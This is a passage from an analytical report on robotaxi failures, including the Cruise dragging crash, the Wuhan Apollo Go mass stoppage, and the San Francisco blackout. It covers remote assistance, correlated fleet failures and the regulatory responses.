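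Remote staff did not prevent the dragging either. A Cruise employee later interviewed agents at the company's remote assistance centre in Arizona. According to the interview notes, one had seen the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet, and another saw that the vehicle "was already pulling over to the side". This evidence is second-hand because Quinn Emanuel could not interview either agent, but it is consistent with the design, in which the vehicle selected its own response to a collision. Cruise's first company-wide message about the dragging came at 3:45 a.m., more than six hours after the crash.

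It is unclear how much distribution shift contributed. A pedestrian thrown in front of a vehicle by another car is a very rare input, but the software that classified the impact may have depended more on written thresholds than on learned patterns. Exponent's public analysis is heavily redacted and does not settle this. The vehicle was not in a degraded state just before the crash, so a hardware fault is an unlikely cause.

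California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, saying the company had failed to disclose the dragging. Cruise recalled its software in November. Koopman (2024) reports that the company dismissed many of its leaders and then cut 24 per cent of its workforce.

Other companies must still decide whether a vehicle should pull over after a collision when a person might be underneath. Waymo's vehicles are also designed to pull over after detecting a collision, whether or not an agent has confirmed it. The company's letter to Markey does not explain how a vehicle would rule out a person underneath.

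### Whether a vehicle waiting in its lane is Level 4

The engineering body SAE International defines levels of driving automation in its J3016 standard. At Level 3, the system does the driving, but a person must be ready to take over when prompted. At Level 4, the system also performs the fallback, within its operational design domain. A robotaxi has nobody on board to take over, so its developers aim for Level 4.

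The 2021 edition, cited in Waymo's letter, defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition meant to reduce the risk of a crash, but sets no limit on how much risk may remain. In Cruise's scheme, for example, each degraded state described the vehicle's remaining ability to reach a minimal risk condition, so even a DS5 vehicle, which could only stop in its lane, could apparently reach one.

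In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that the definition needs a minimum standard of safety that a stop must meet. He wrote after the San Francisco blackout, when Waymo vehicles stood in junctions and traffic lanes. He would call a vehicle Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for help. If it "would simply pause in an active lane of traffic" where a human driver would not, he considers Level 3 arguably more accurate.

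Smith reasons that a vehicle that stays in a live lane until a remote agent answers depends on that agent to complete the fallback, which a Level 4 system is supposed to do without human help. He also regrets a possible change of name to "mitigated risk condition". The new name might make matters worse, since almost any stop mitigates some risk.

Developers maintain that their systems can operate without remote help. Nuro describes its system as Level 4. Waymo says a vehicle that loses contact with remote staff can drive on to a suitable place and pull over, and Zoox says its robotaxis can pull over without a connection. On this view, remote agents make the service smoother but are never part of the fallback.

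These statements concern a vehicle that has lost its connection, whereas Smith is asking about one that is connected and waiting for a slow answer. Markey's office adds that a vehicle may be unable to get off the road without the guidance it is waiting for. Smith's label is also imperfect, because a Level 3 system hands the driving to a person, while Waymo's agents only give advice. A vehicle that waits in its lane for an answer does not fit either level neatly.

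The case for a minimum safety threshold is stronger than the case for the Level 3 label. California's regulations define a minimal risk condition as a "low-risk operating condition", which sounds stricter than SAE's wording but also sets no threshold. A threshold would be difficult to write because the safest available place to stop depends on the road and on what the vehicle can still do. A vehicle with no working driving system may have to stop in its lane. A threshold would not prevent such a stop, but it would require the operator to record it as a failure to reach a minimal risk condition.

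### Rejecting advice and overriding the vehicle

All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. In one of Waymo's demonstration videos, an agent suggests a path, and the vehicle waits because a cyclist is about to cross it. Once the road clears, the vehicle backs up to make space, then rejoins the traffic when the agent proposes it.

Such a check works best against dangers that the sensors can detect and is weaker against a wrong statement of fact. When the agent in Michigan wrongly answered that a school bus had no active signals, the Waymo accepted the answer. The vehicle had requested confirmation of that very point, so it may have had little basis for rejecting the answer.

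A vehicle can also reject good advice. If its software mistakes a cloud of steam for a solid object, it may reject every path through the steam that a remote agent suggests. Smith speculates that something similar happened in the blackout, with vehicles rejecting moves that remote staff recommended. Waymo's own explanation was a backlog of requests. But according to KQED, a deputy chief of San Francisco's fire department told the March hearing that firefighters have to move stalled vehicles when remote staff cannot, which sometimes happens.

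The best argument for an override is that a person looking at the camera feed may see at once that the road is clear, and moving the car a few metres could free a junction.

The first argument against remote driving is delay. If the signal takes 150 milliseconds in each direction, a remote driver's command reaches the wheels about 300 milliseconds after the camera captures the image, not counting the driver's reaction time. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay this long can make remote driving dangerous. A vehicle travels four metres in that time at 30 mph, 1.3 metres at 10 mph and 27 centimetres at 2 mph, so restricting remote driving to low speeds removes much of the danger.

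Remote overrides do not improve the operator's view of the scene. An operator with an override might have moved the Cruise vehicle out of traffic without realising that a woman was beneath it. Hackers could also target a remote control system, which is one reason Aurora gives for not building one. And an override is useless if the vehicle stopped because it lost its connection.

Letting a remote operator override the software seems reasonable when the vehicle is stopped and will move only at walking pace, the operator has a clear view all around it, and the software still brakes for anything it detects nearby. Tesla's arrangement comes closest to this, but the automated driving system has to allow access first. If it doesn't, somebody has to go to the vehicle.

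## Why vehicles in one fleet fail together

An operator can send someone to one stuck robotaxi more easily than to a hundred. On the night of 31 March 2026, at least 100 Apollo Go vehicles stopped on the roads of Wuhan. This was a correlated failure, the kind in which vehicles fail together far more often than they would if each failed independently. Such failures usually have a common cause, a single trigger or shared component that makes many vehicles fail at once.

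Besides their software, data connections and remote staff, the vehicles in a fleet share a map, central computers, and local weather and events. They also share streets, so a vehicle that stops can trap others behind it.

### What correlation does to the numbers

Suppose a fleet has N vehicles, and each has a probability p of stopping in any given hour. The average number of stopped vehicles is Np, whether or not the stops are related. The variance, which measures how far the number swings around that average, depends on the correlation:

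variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Here ρ is the correlation between any two vehicles. It is 0 if their stops are independent and 1 if they always stop together. Each vehicle adds p(1 − p) to the variance, and each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs adds ρp(1 − p). The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the fleet size, so even a tiny correlation can add a lot of variance in a large fleet. With 1,000 vehicles, a ρ of 0.001 nearly doubles the variance compared with independent stops.

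In a hypothetical fleet of N = 1,000 vehicles, each with a probability p = 0.001 of stopping in a given hour, one vehicle stops per hour on average. If the stops are independent, the chance that ten or more vehicles stop in the same hour is about 1 in 10 million, which is roughly once in a thousand years.

Now suppose that a shared fault stops half the fleet in 0.1 per cent of hours, and that each vehicle stops with a probability of 0.0005 in all other hours. The average is almost unchanged, but ten or more vehicles now stop together nearly nine times a year.

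| | Independent stops | Rare shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number stopped per hour | 1 | 1 |
| Average in an hour without the fault | 1 | 0.5 |
| Variance | About 1 | About 250 |
| Correlation ρ | 0 | About 0.25 |
| Chance of ten or more at once | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 |

The more dangerous fleet looks better most of the time. Nearly half of all 30-day periods would pass without the shared fault, and an operator who measured reliability during one of those fault-free periods would find half the true rate of stops. A month without a mass stoppage is therefore weak evidence that one is unlikely. At the 95 per cent confidence level, it rules out only faults that occur in more than about 0.4 per cent of hours, four times the real rate in this example.

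When vehicles' stops are correlated, enlarging the fleet does little to reduce variation in the share of vehicles that stop. If stops are independent, the standard deviation of that share falls from 0.1 per cent of the fleet at 1,000 vehicles to 0.05 per cent at 4,000. With a correlation (ρ) of 0.25 between vehicles' stops, it is about 1.6 per cent at either size.

### The beta-factor model

Nuclear engineers have long had a similar problem with backup equipment. In 1975, Karl Fleming of the reactor company General Atomic proposed the beta-factor model, which divides a component's failures into independent ones and ones with a shared cause. The share with a shared cause is called β. If each of two backup pumps fails with probability q when the operators need it, then

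P(both fail) ≈ [(1 − β)q]² + βq

With q = 0.001 and β = 0.05, the independent term is about 9 in 10 million and the shared term is 1 in 20,000, about 55 times larger. A third pump would cut the independent term to less than one in a billion but leave the shared term unchanged.

A robotaxi's backups can fail from the same cause as the systems they back up. Remote assistance, for example, is a backup for the driving software, but a lost connection could both stop the vehicle and cut off the remote agent.

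Fleming's model assumes that a common cause disables every component, which is too crude for a fleet. A flood may affect one district, and a failed server may affect only the vehicles connected to it. Later models let a shared event disable a fraction f of the components. When p is small and shared events are rare, this gives a simple approximation for the correlation:

ρ ≈ βf

In the invented fleet, about half of all stops happen during the shared fault, so β is 0.5. The fault stops half the vehicles, so f is also 0.5, and ρ is 0.25. But ρ would also be 0.25 if every stop came from a fault that halted a quarter of the fleet. The first fleet would have 500 vehicles stopped on the streets at once about nine times a year, while the second would have 250 stopped about 35 times a year. A city preparing for a mass stoppage therefore needs to know f and how often the faults occur, as well as ρ.

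Nuclear analysts estimate β by pooling records from many plants. Robotaxi operators have had few mass stoppages and have published little about their causes, so any β for a commercial fleet would be close to a guess.

### Whether different software would help

An operator could try to reduce the correlation by running different driving software on different vehicles. The classic test of this idea is John Knight and Nancy Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran every program on the same million random inputs.

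The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared with about 130 times expected if the failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published a mathematical explanation the year before. Some inputs are harder than others, and they are harder for everyone. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's work fails on a particular input. Then

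P(two programs both fail) = (average θ)² + variance of θ

Independence would give only the first term. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose, with invented figures, that θ, the probability that a program fails on a given input, is 0.1 for the hardest 1 per cent of inputs and zero for the rest. The average θ is then 0.001. If their failures were independent, two programs would both fail on one input in a million, but the true figure is one in 10,000. Two copies of the same program would both fail on one input in 1,000, because whenever one fails, so does the other.

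In this example, different software prevents 90 per cent of the joint failures, but there are still 100 times as many as there would be if the systems failed independently. Learned driving networks might benefit less, because two teams that train on similar recordings will probably both have few examples of the same situations. A second system would also double the testing. Operators run two versions at once during a staged update, but the new version usually shares most of its code and data with the old one.

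### The same software and map

Two Waymos made the same mistake in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was pulling a pickup truck that faced backwards and sat at an angle across the centre turn lane and a traffic lane. An empty Waymo hit the pickup. The tow truck carried on, and a few minutes later another empty Waymo hit the same pickup, according to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024). The collisions caused minor damage and no injuries.

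Waymo found that its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's movement because the pickup and the tow truck pointed in different directions. Vehicles normally move roughly the way they face, so their orientation helps predict where they will go. The software may have predicted that the pickup would leave the lane, although Waymo did not describe the predicted path. The scene was also unusual because the tow truck was improperly driving straight along the shared turn lane, as Shepardson (2024) reports in *Waymo Recalls 444 Self-Driving Vehicles Over Software Error*.

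If a human driver had hit the pickup, the next driver might still have judged it correctly. The second Waymo had the same software as the first and met nearly the same scene, so once the first had hit the pickup, the second was much more likely to hit it too. Waymo's engineers could not have prevented the second collision by correcting the software, because they needed nine days to develop and test an update. They began installing it on 20 December and finished on 12 January. Warning other nearby vehicles about the tow truck might have prevented the second collision.

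Shared software puts every vehicle in a fleet at risk, but only those that encounter the situation that triggers the fault will fail. A moving tow truck passes a few robotaxis before it reaches its destination, while a freeway lane closure can last all night, so more vehicles may encounter it. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymos drove into construction lanes in the Bay Area.

A map error can spread in the same way. If a map shows a closed ramp as open, the routing software may keep sending vehicles to it. After several Waymos entered closures in Phoenix in April 2026, the company improved how its vehicles got information about closures, which suggests that outdated road information contributed.

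### One event across a district

Vehicles can also fail together without sharing a faulty component. Suppose a storm reaches a district with 300 robotaxis and raises each one's chance of stopping within the hour from 0.1 to 5 per cent. Even if the vehicles do not affect one another, 15 of them would stop in that hour on average, and the chance of ten or more stopping would be about 93 per cent.

An engineer who knew about the storm could treat these stops as independent, but an average over the whole year would hide the risk.

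Operators make it more likely that many vehicles will meet the same problem at once by concentrating them where people want rides. In San Francisco's blackout of December 2025, for example, many vehicles came to dead traffic signals at about the same time. Fireworks displays and concerts also attract robotaxis, and the crowds there close streets and overload mobile networks.

### Cruise's lost connections

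Cruise's stoppages in San Francisco show how a connection fault can spread through a fleet on ordinary streets. *Cruise's Robot Car Outages Are Jamming Up San Francisco* (Aarian Marshall, Wired, 2022) describes internal documents about two of them. In one, on 18 May 2022, Cruise lost contact with its entire fleet for about 20 minutes. Staff could not see where the vehicles were, speak to passengers, or use the system that normally helped them move stopped vehicles to the side of the road.

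On the night of 28 June 2022, nearly 60 vehicles stopped over about 90 minutes after losing contact with a Cruise server. As many as 20 of them jammed one part of the city. The fault that stopped the vehicles also disabled the tools for moving them, which made the problem more serious than the number of vehicles suggests.

On 11 August 2023, about ten Cruise vehicles blocked streets in San Francisco's North Beach district. The day before, California's utilities regulator had voted to let Cruise charge for driverless rides across the city at any hour. Cruise said crowds at the Outside Lands music festival had overloaded the mobile network and delayed its connection to the vehicles. The festival was several miles away in Golden Gate Park, so it is not obvious why an overload there would stop vehicles in North Beach. Distant parts of a mobile network can share equipment, however.

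If Cruise's explanation is right, a second network could have helped, provided it did not overload at the same time as the first. Cruise could also have designed its vehicles to keep driving and park without a connection, which Waymo says its own vehicles can do.

### The Wuhan outage

The largest known failure of this kind began in Wuhan at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026. Apollo Go vehicles stopped on main roads and elevated expressways, some in the fast lane with their hazard lights flashing (TechNode, *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays*, 2026). Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that several stopped in the main lanes of the Third Ring Expressway.

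The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* reports that a traffic police officer, in a video published by the Shanghai news outlet The Paper, put the number of stopped robotaxis at 100 or more. Other accounts give 80 to 100. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* reports that Apollo Go had more than 1,000 driverless vehicles in Wuhan, so the outage stopped roughly a tenth of the local fleet.

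Coincidence can't explain why so many vehicles stopped that evening. Even if each of 1,000 vehicles had an independent 1 per cent chance of stopping, the probability of 100 or more stopping would be less than one in 10⁶⁰. The reported share is also puzzling, because a complete failure of a central service might be expected to stop every vehicle on the road. Many vehicles may have been parked or charging, the fault may have affected only some servers or part of the network, or the officer may have counted only the vehicles the police knew about.

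Passengers had very different experiences. One told the Chinese outlet Red Star News that his car hesitated as it set off, turned a corner and stopped. A message on the screen said that the driving system was abnormal, that he should stay buckled in and that staff would arrive in about five minutes. He waited ten minutes, then pressed the SOS button. An agent answered within seconds, blamed a network fault and offered a refund, and he opened the door and left. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a report on the service's later restart, repeats his account.

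Internet Info Agency reports that other passengers could not reach customer service for long periods and that the app still showed trips as normal. The doors could open, but some passengers were afraid to step out into fast traffic and called the police instead. Local media reported that some waited nearly two hours.

Police reported no injuries, but Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, notes that videos showed other cars hitting stopped robotaxis from behind. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary published 100 days after the outage, also describes several rear-end collisions. Stopping in a fast lane was evidently unsafe even with hazard lights flashing.

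### Rival explanations for Wuhan

In their preliminary finding, police cited a "system failure" but did not identify which part failed. Apollo Go's customer service staff told local media that the trouble was linked to network abnormalities, according to EVMagz, but they may only have been repeating a script prepared that night.

The Paper quoted industry insiders who thought something unexpected had triggered a safety self-check, which deliberately stopped the vehicles. Experts cited by Internet Info Agency suspected a break in the communication links. 凤凰网 stated as fact, without naming a source, that the vehicles lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and stopped under their "minimal risk strategy".

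These explanations are compatible. A network fault could have cut the link to the cloud, a self-check could have detected the loss, and the software could then have ordered each vehicle to stop. Alternatively, a central computer could have sent out bad data while the network worked normally, or a fault in a recent software release could have appeared on many vehicles at once.

The passenger's SOS call shows that at least one stopped car still had a working voice connection. This does not rule out a network failure, because a car can carry calls and driving data over separate channels. Baidu could settle the question with logs showing when each vehicle lost contact, when it stopped, and whether it recovered once the connection returned.

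Baidu has not published them. In its August earnings call, Baidu (2026) attributed a temporary effect on ride numbers to "operational adjustments in certain domestic cities due to regulatory considerations". It said it had carried out a systematic review to make its driving systems more robust and its operating processes more rigorous, and that service had begun to resume in the affected cities. It did not name Wuhan or a cause. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), an account of Baidu's November results, describes progress in Shenzhen, Dubai, London and Hong Kong but does not mention Wuhan either.

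Because Baidu's failure hasn't been explained beyond the words "system failure", other operators can't tell which precaution to take. They could check their own server capacity if the cause was an overloaded server, but adding servers wouldn't help if it was an oversensitive self-check.

### How Chinese regulators responded

Apollo Go suspended its whole Wuhan service the next day. On 2 April, an official at the city's transport bureau said an investigation into the root cause was under way and the authorities would publish its conclusions. Nearly four months later, neither the government nor Baidu had publicly explained the outage, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report.

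The national response began on 14 April, when three ministries ordered local authorities to inspect their road-testing programmes and correct any problems (People's Government of Hunan Province, *China Urges Orderly Road Testing of Intelligent Connected Vehicles*, 2026). Reuters' *Robotaxi Incident Prompts China to Recheck Smart Car Road Tests* (2026) links the order to the Wuhan outage.

A reported halt to new permits is less certain. On 29 April, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that China had stopped issuing licences for Level 4 vehicles. Companies could not add robotaxis, start new test projects or enter new cities (The Star, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, 2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and the ministries did not respond to its questions (The Standard, *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage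 Bloomberg News reports*). In July, Bloomberg's sources said that regulators had finished their review in late June and that some cities were gradually issuing permits again. One of the first went to Momenta, for trials in Shenzhen.

The halt probably happened. Bloomberg's two reports are consistent, and Baidu's reference to "regulatory considerations" fits a period of official restrictions, although Baidu was describing existing services, not new permits. But both reports rely on unnamed sources, and no ministry has publicly confirmed a nationwide freeze. Existing services continued elsewhere, and Baidu's rivals Pony AI and WeRide said their Chinese operations were running normally.

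Apollo Go returned to Wuhan gradually. From early July, residents posted pictures of its cars on the streets, some with safety drivers inside. By August, users could order rides in some suburban districts, FintecDaily reports. A user in the city's economic development zone completed a trip, but in Caidian district orders went unanswered for long periods. The service avoided the busy centre, where a second mass stoppage would have done the most harm.

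On 4 August, the industry ministry announced China's first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 driving systems. It takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026), and TechNode reports that it covers remote assistance. The draft submitted for approval in June addressed the kind of failure suspected in Wuhan. According to 凤凰网, it required a vehicle with an unstable connection or no remote assistance to respond reasonably using its onboard system.

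Such a rule would keep a lost connection from causing a vehicle to stop in a live lane. Vehicles could still lose their connection together, and a hundred of them looking for somewhere to park could still disrupt traffic. The rule also wouldn't help if the onboard software itself had failed. According to Dolphin Research's *BIDU (Trans)* (2026), Baidu told investors that Apollo Go had contributed technical and operating experience to the Level 4 requirements.

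OECD's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law Reform* (2026) also says the outage prompted proposals for new duties on autonomous vehicles and their manufacturers. That account is an AI-generated summary, so it is weak evidence that the outage led to the proposals.

### Shared staff and blocked streets

Failures that began separately can become linked when vehicles share remote staff. Suppose that 70 agents are on duty, about Waymo's number in early 2026, and that each request takes an agent one minute. If 70 vehicles request help at once, all of them get an answer within a minute. If 700 do, the last ones wait ten minutes, even if their questions are easy. A vehicle's delay therefore depends on how many other vehicles need help, perhaps in another city.

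Agents also share training and instructions. If a company's guidance on school bus signals were unclear, many agents might give the same wrong answer, and adding more agents would not fix the problem.

Stopped vehicles can then trap one another. Let m be the average number of other robotaxis that each stopped one traps. Those vehicles may trap m more each, and so on. If m is below 1, a single stop leads on average to this many stops in total, including itself:

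total stops = 1 / (1 − m)

In this simple model, one initial stop leads to an average of about 1.7 stops in total when m = 0.4, and five when m = 0.8. If m reaches 1, the average has no limit, so the jam can keep growing until no nearby robotaxis are left to join it or somebody clears the street.

The number trapped depends partly on how many robotaxis are in the area. If an operator doubles its fleet on the same streets, m could roughly double from 0.4 to 0.8, which would nearly triple the total number of stops. A fleet's past record on narrow streets may therefore understate how many stops it will have there as it grows.

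Vehicles with the same software can also trigger unwanted behaviour in one another, even when their perception works correctly. In August 2024, Waymos manoeuvring in a San Francisco car park honked at each other through the night. Waymo said it had added a feature that sounded the horn when another vehicle backed up too close. The feature made sense for a robotaxi among human drivers, but in the car park the other vehicle was usually another Waymo. The honking disturbed neighbours' sleep but put nobody in danger, and Waymo changed the software.

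### Human drivers also fail together

Human drivers also fail together, so it would be unfair to compare a robotaxi fleet with human drivers who make independent mistakes. In October 2023, fog and smoke contributed to crashes involving 158 vehicles on Interstate 55 in Louisiana, and at least seven people died. Ice can send dozens of cars sliding on the same bridge. Drivers can also share a map error, as in June 2019, when Google Maps sent nearly 100 drivers along a dirt road near Denver's airport and many got stuck in the mud.

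For weather, the objection is largely right. Fog is a shared cause of failure for anyone who depends on seeing the road, and a pile-up at motorway speed is much worse than a line of stopped robotaxis. A comparison should measure the share of human-driven cars and the share of robotaxis that crash or stop on the same streets during the same event.

Human drivers vary more. Some slow down early in fog, some pull off the road and some carry on too fast. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, they behave more like different programs than like copies of one. They still have trouble with the same hard situations, but one driver's mistake is much weaker evidence of what the next will do.

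Human drivers don't depend on an operator's server or on an answer from a remote agent. A driver whose phone loses its connection may get lost but can still pull over. Wuhan's other traffic was still moving on 31 March, as the rear-end collisions show, so a general hazard such as fog or ice is unlikely to explain why the robotaxis stopped.

Central control also has advantages. An operator can move every vehicle out of a district before a forecast storm, and it can correct a prediction error across the whole fleet within weeks, as Waymo did after the second collision with the pickup. No comparable update can improve how every human driver understands fog. But a fleet-wide update can also spread a mistake to every vehicle, and the operator cannot send corrections or instructions to vehicles that have lost their connection.

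## The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic signals across nearly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo robotaxis stopped at junctions throughout the affected area. Most were probably still connected to the company. They had sent remote staff confirmation requests about the dark signals, but the staff received more than they could answer.

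### From the fire to the restart

The blackout began with a fire at a substation of PG&E, the regional utility. According to PG&E (2025), the main outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later, when about 130,000 customers had no power. Waymo (2026) reports in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that some traffic signals were dark as early as noon, so a few may have failed before the main outage.

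Robotaxis were in the way almost from the start. Firefighters reached the substation at 2:20 p.m. and found a Waymo blocking traffic, which they had to move so that other crews could get in. This account comes from SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing by the city's transport agency on behalf of its police, fire and emergency departments. At about 2:30 p.m., someone phoned 311, the city's non-emergency line, about a stationary robotaxi at a dark signal on Geary Boulevard, according to Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell (2025), in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*

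Waymo says its vehicles had no notable trouble crossing dark junctions in these first hours. At about 3 p.m. it began returning some of them to their depots, but only because its own buildings had lost power. It kept carrying passengers, and an hour later it told the San Francisco Chronicle that it was still serving the city and monitoring the situation (*CA*, 2026, Mass Transit's reprint of the Chronicle story).

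At about 5 p.m., the number of confirmation requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. An ambulance that set out at 5:14 p.m. for an address near Natoma and 7th Streets was 40 minutes late after a stopped Waymo blocked its way. City staff phoned Waymo's hotline for emergency services at 5:28, then again at 5:55 to ask when a field team would arrive.

A building caught fire in Chinatown during the same hour. The first fire crew arrived at 5:36 p.m., but a Waymo stopped across Grant Avenue delayed another crew. The city had already messaged robotaxi companies to avoid the area. A dispatcher phoned the hotline at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later.

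Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, about the blocked fire engine at 5:46 p.m. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55. Lurie later said he had phoned the company and asked it to clear the streets immediately, and that it complied (Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025)). The texts do not show when he called, so it is unclear whether the call prompted the suspension.

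After the suspension, vehicles still had to reach a depot or a parking space, often through the same dark junctions. Complaints to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m. At 8:24 p.m., Mawakana told Lurie that the locations he had reported were clear and that every car had pulled over or was heading back to base.

Tow truck operators told Axios that they spent hours removing Waymos before the company resumed service on Sunday. Fortune (2025) puts the restart in the afternoon, while Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell put Waymo's announcement at 7 p.m. Waymo did not resume service in the districts that still had no power. PG&E reconnected its last customers early on Tuesday 23 December.

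### A rule that needed spare staff

Waymo's existing rule for dark signals is that its vehicles treat the junction as a four-way stop, where every vehicle halts and drivers take turns to cross. Three days after the blackout, Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its vehicles had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday. The figure is presumably a count of crossings, so it can include the same junction many times. Waymo does not say how many crossings needed a confirmation first.

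In some cases, a vehicle requested confirmation before it crossed, then waited for the answer. This check is useful because a signal that looks dark may have only one faulty lamp, or a police officer may be directing traffic. Waymo introduced these checks during its early deployment and says they worked well in smaller outages.

An invented example shows why these requests could work in a small outage and fail in a large one. Suppose that one in four crossings of a dark signal prompts a request. A neighbourhood outage with 120 such crossings an hour generates 30 requests, or one every two minutes, and a small team can answer each within seconds. A blackout with 3,600 crossings an hour generates 900 requests, or 15 a minute. Each vehicle follows the same rule in both outages, but the team has 30 times as much work in the blackout.

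This explains how a surge could happen but not why it came at 5 p.m., two hours after the outage peaked. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo product director Chinmay Jain blamed the scale of the blackout as it continued into the evening and the system's caution at fully dark signals. Nightfall may have contributed. The sun sets just before 5 p.m. in San Francisco in late December, and a driver quoted in Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) recalled heavy rain. Training data tend to cover the combination of dead signals, unlit streets and rain poorly, so the software may have become less certain at each junction. Traffic may also have been heavier. Waymo could check its logs to see whether the share of crossings that prompted a request rose after dark.

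### How a backlog builds and clears

Suppose, again with invented figures, that remote staff can clear 10 requests a minute but 15 arrive. The backlog grows by five a minute, so 300 requests are waiting after an hour. If staff answer them in order, a new request waits 300 ÷ 10 = 30 minutes. If arrivals then fall to five a minute, the backlog shrinks by five a minute and takes another hour to clear.

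| Minutes since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None |
| 20 | 100 | 10 minutes |
| 60 | 300 | 30 minutes |
| 90 | 150 | 15 minutes |
| 120 | 0 | None |

Half an hour after the surge ends, a new request still waits 15 minutes. This delay is consistent with what happened in San Francisco that evening, when complaints were most frequent after Waymo suspended service. If the operator had cut arrivals to five a minute 20 minutes into the surge, instead of 60, the longest wait would have been 10 minutes and the backlog would have cleared 20 minutes after the cut.

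The operator could avoid the backlog by putting 50 per cent more staff on duty, or by changing the software so that vehicles send a third fewer requests. Extra requests cause little delay until the total rate exceeds the limit of 10 a minute, after which the wait keeps growing for as long as the surge lasts.

A vehicle that is waiting for an answer sends few new requests, but this model assumes that requests arrive at the same rate however many vehicles are waiting. Suppose the 15 requests a minute come from 600 moving vehicles, each of which sends one every 40 minutes on average. Once 200 vehicles are waiting, the 400 still moving send 10 requests a minute. The staff can keep up with that, so the backlog would level off at 200 and the wait at 20 minutes.

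But a waiting vehicle also blocks others. A robotaxi behind it may request help to get around it, and human drivers who swerve past can create situations in which a third vehicle needs help. If each waiting vehicle caused one extra request every 40 minutes, that would replace the request it no longer sent itself, and the backlog would again grow by five a minute. If it caused more than one, the backlog would grow faster than in the simple model.

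Blocking can also waste an agent's answer, because a vehicle told that it can cross still can't move if another Waymo is stopped in front of it. By the time the street clears, the scene may have changed enough for the vehicle to send a second request about the same junction.

### Counting stoppages and vehicles

Waymo's filing lists 1,593 stoppage events in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The regulator defines a stoppage event as a stop of at least two minutes in which the vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. One vehicle can have several. Waymo also reports that 829 of its vehicles drove in the area during those 11 hours. It has not said how many of them stopped, but if all of them did, they averaged 1.9 stoppage events each.

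Some accounts mix up the two figures. KQED reported more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported more than 1,500 stalled ones. That would be nearly twice Waymo's Bay Area fleet, which Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, puts at more than 800 vehicles at the time. A Waymo spokesperson gave The Voice of San Francisco a similar figure for the outage zone.

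The 1,593 stoppages are an imperfect measure of the disruption. Waymo points out that they include ordinary waits in traffic and stops behind other stationary vehicles, and that remote staff sometimes helped a vehicle that might have moved off by itself. But the count leaves out stops shorter than two minutes. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), which opposes Waymo's expansion, argues that much shorter stops can cause long queues at a dark junction. That is plausible when drivers are unsure whose turn it is.

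A three-minute stop and a fifty-minute stop also count the same. The 1,593 stops of at least two minutes add up to at least 53 hours of standing time, but the true total could be several times higher.

More than 96 per cent of the stoppages ended when the vehicle drove on by itself, and people retrieved the rest. Published counts of the retrievals differ slightly. The city inferred "as many as 64" from 4 per cent of the 1,593 stoppages, while SFCTA gives at least 63. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 vehicles and that first responders had moved two more.

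Those last two figures add up to 64 retrievals, which would mean that 95.98 per cent of the stopped vehicles drove on, just short of the "over 96%" in Waymo's filing. The difference is one vehicle, and Waymo may have counted a slightly different area or period. More importantly, the retrievals include vehicles parked out of the flow of traffic, so the total overstates how many vehicles staff had to clear from live lanes.

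Waymo and the city disagree more about how often first responders had to step in. Waymo knew of two vehicles that responders had moved by hand. The city documented at least four such incidents and believes it missed others, because its crews had more urgent work than filling in forms.

City records, unlike Waymo's, also allow a comparison with a normal day. SFMTA identified 42 separate incidents involving robotaxis between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. People were probably more inclined to complain during a blackout, but that is unlikely to explain a sevenfold rise. A quarter of the reports mentioned more than one robotaxi. In seven incidents, stationary Waymos blocked the city's public transport vehicles, delaying one for 41 minutes.

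### The hotline calls

Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes. The average call lasted five minutes, but one lasted 53 minutes and the other 30 averaged less than three and a half. Some of the short calls may have ended because the dispatcher gave up.

KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* describes the longest call as a 53-minute wait on hold, but according to the city's more precise filing, the dispatcher was on hold for most of that time. The filing does not connect this call with the delayed ambulance or either fire.

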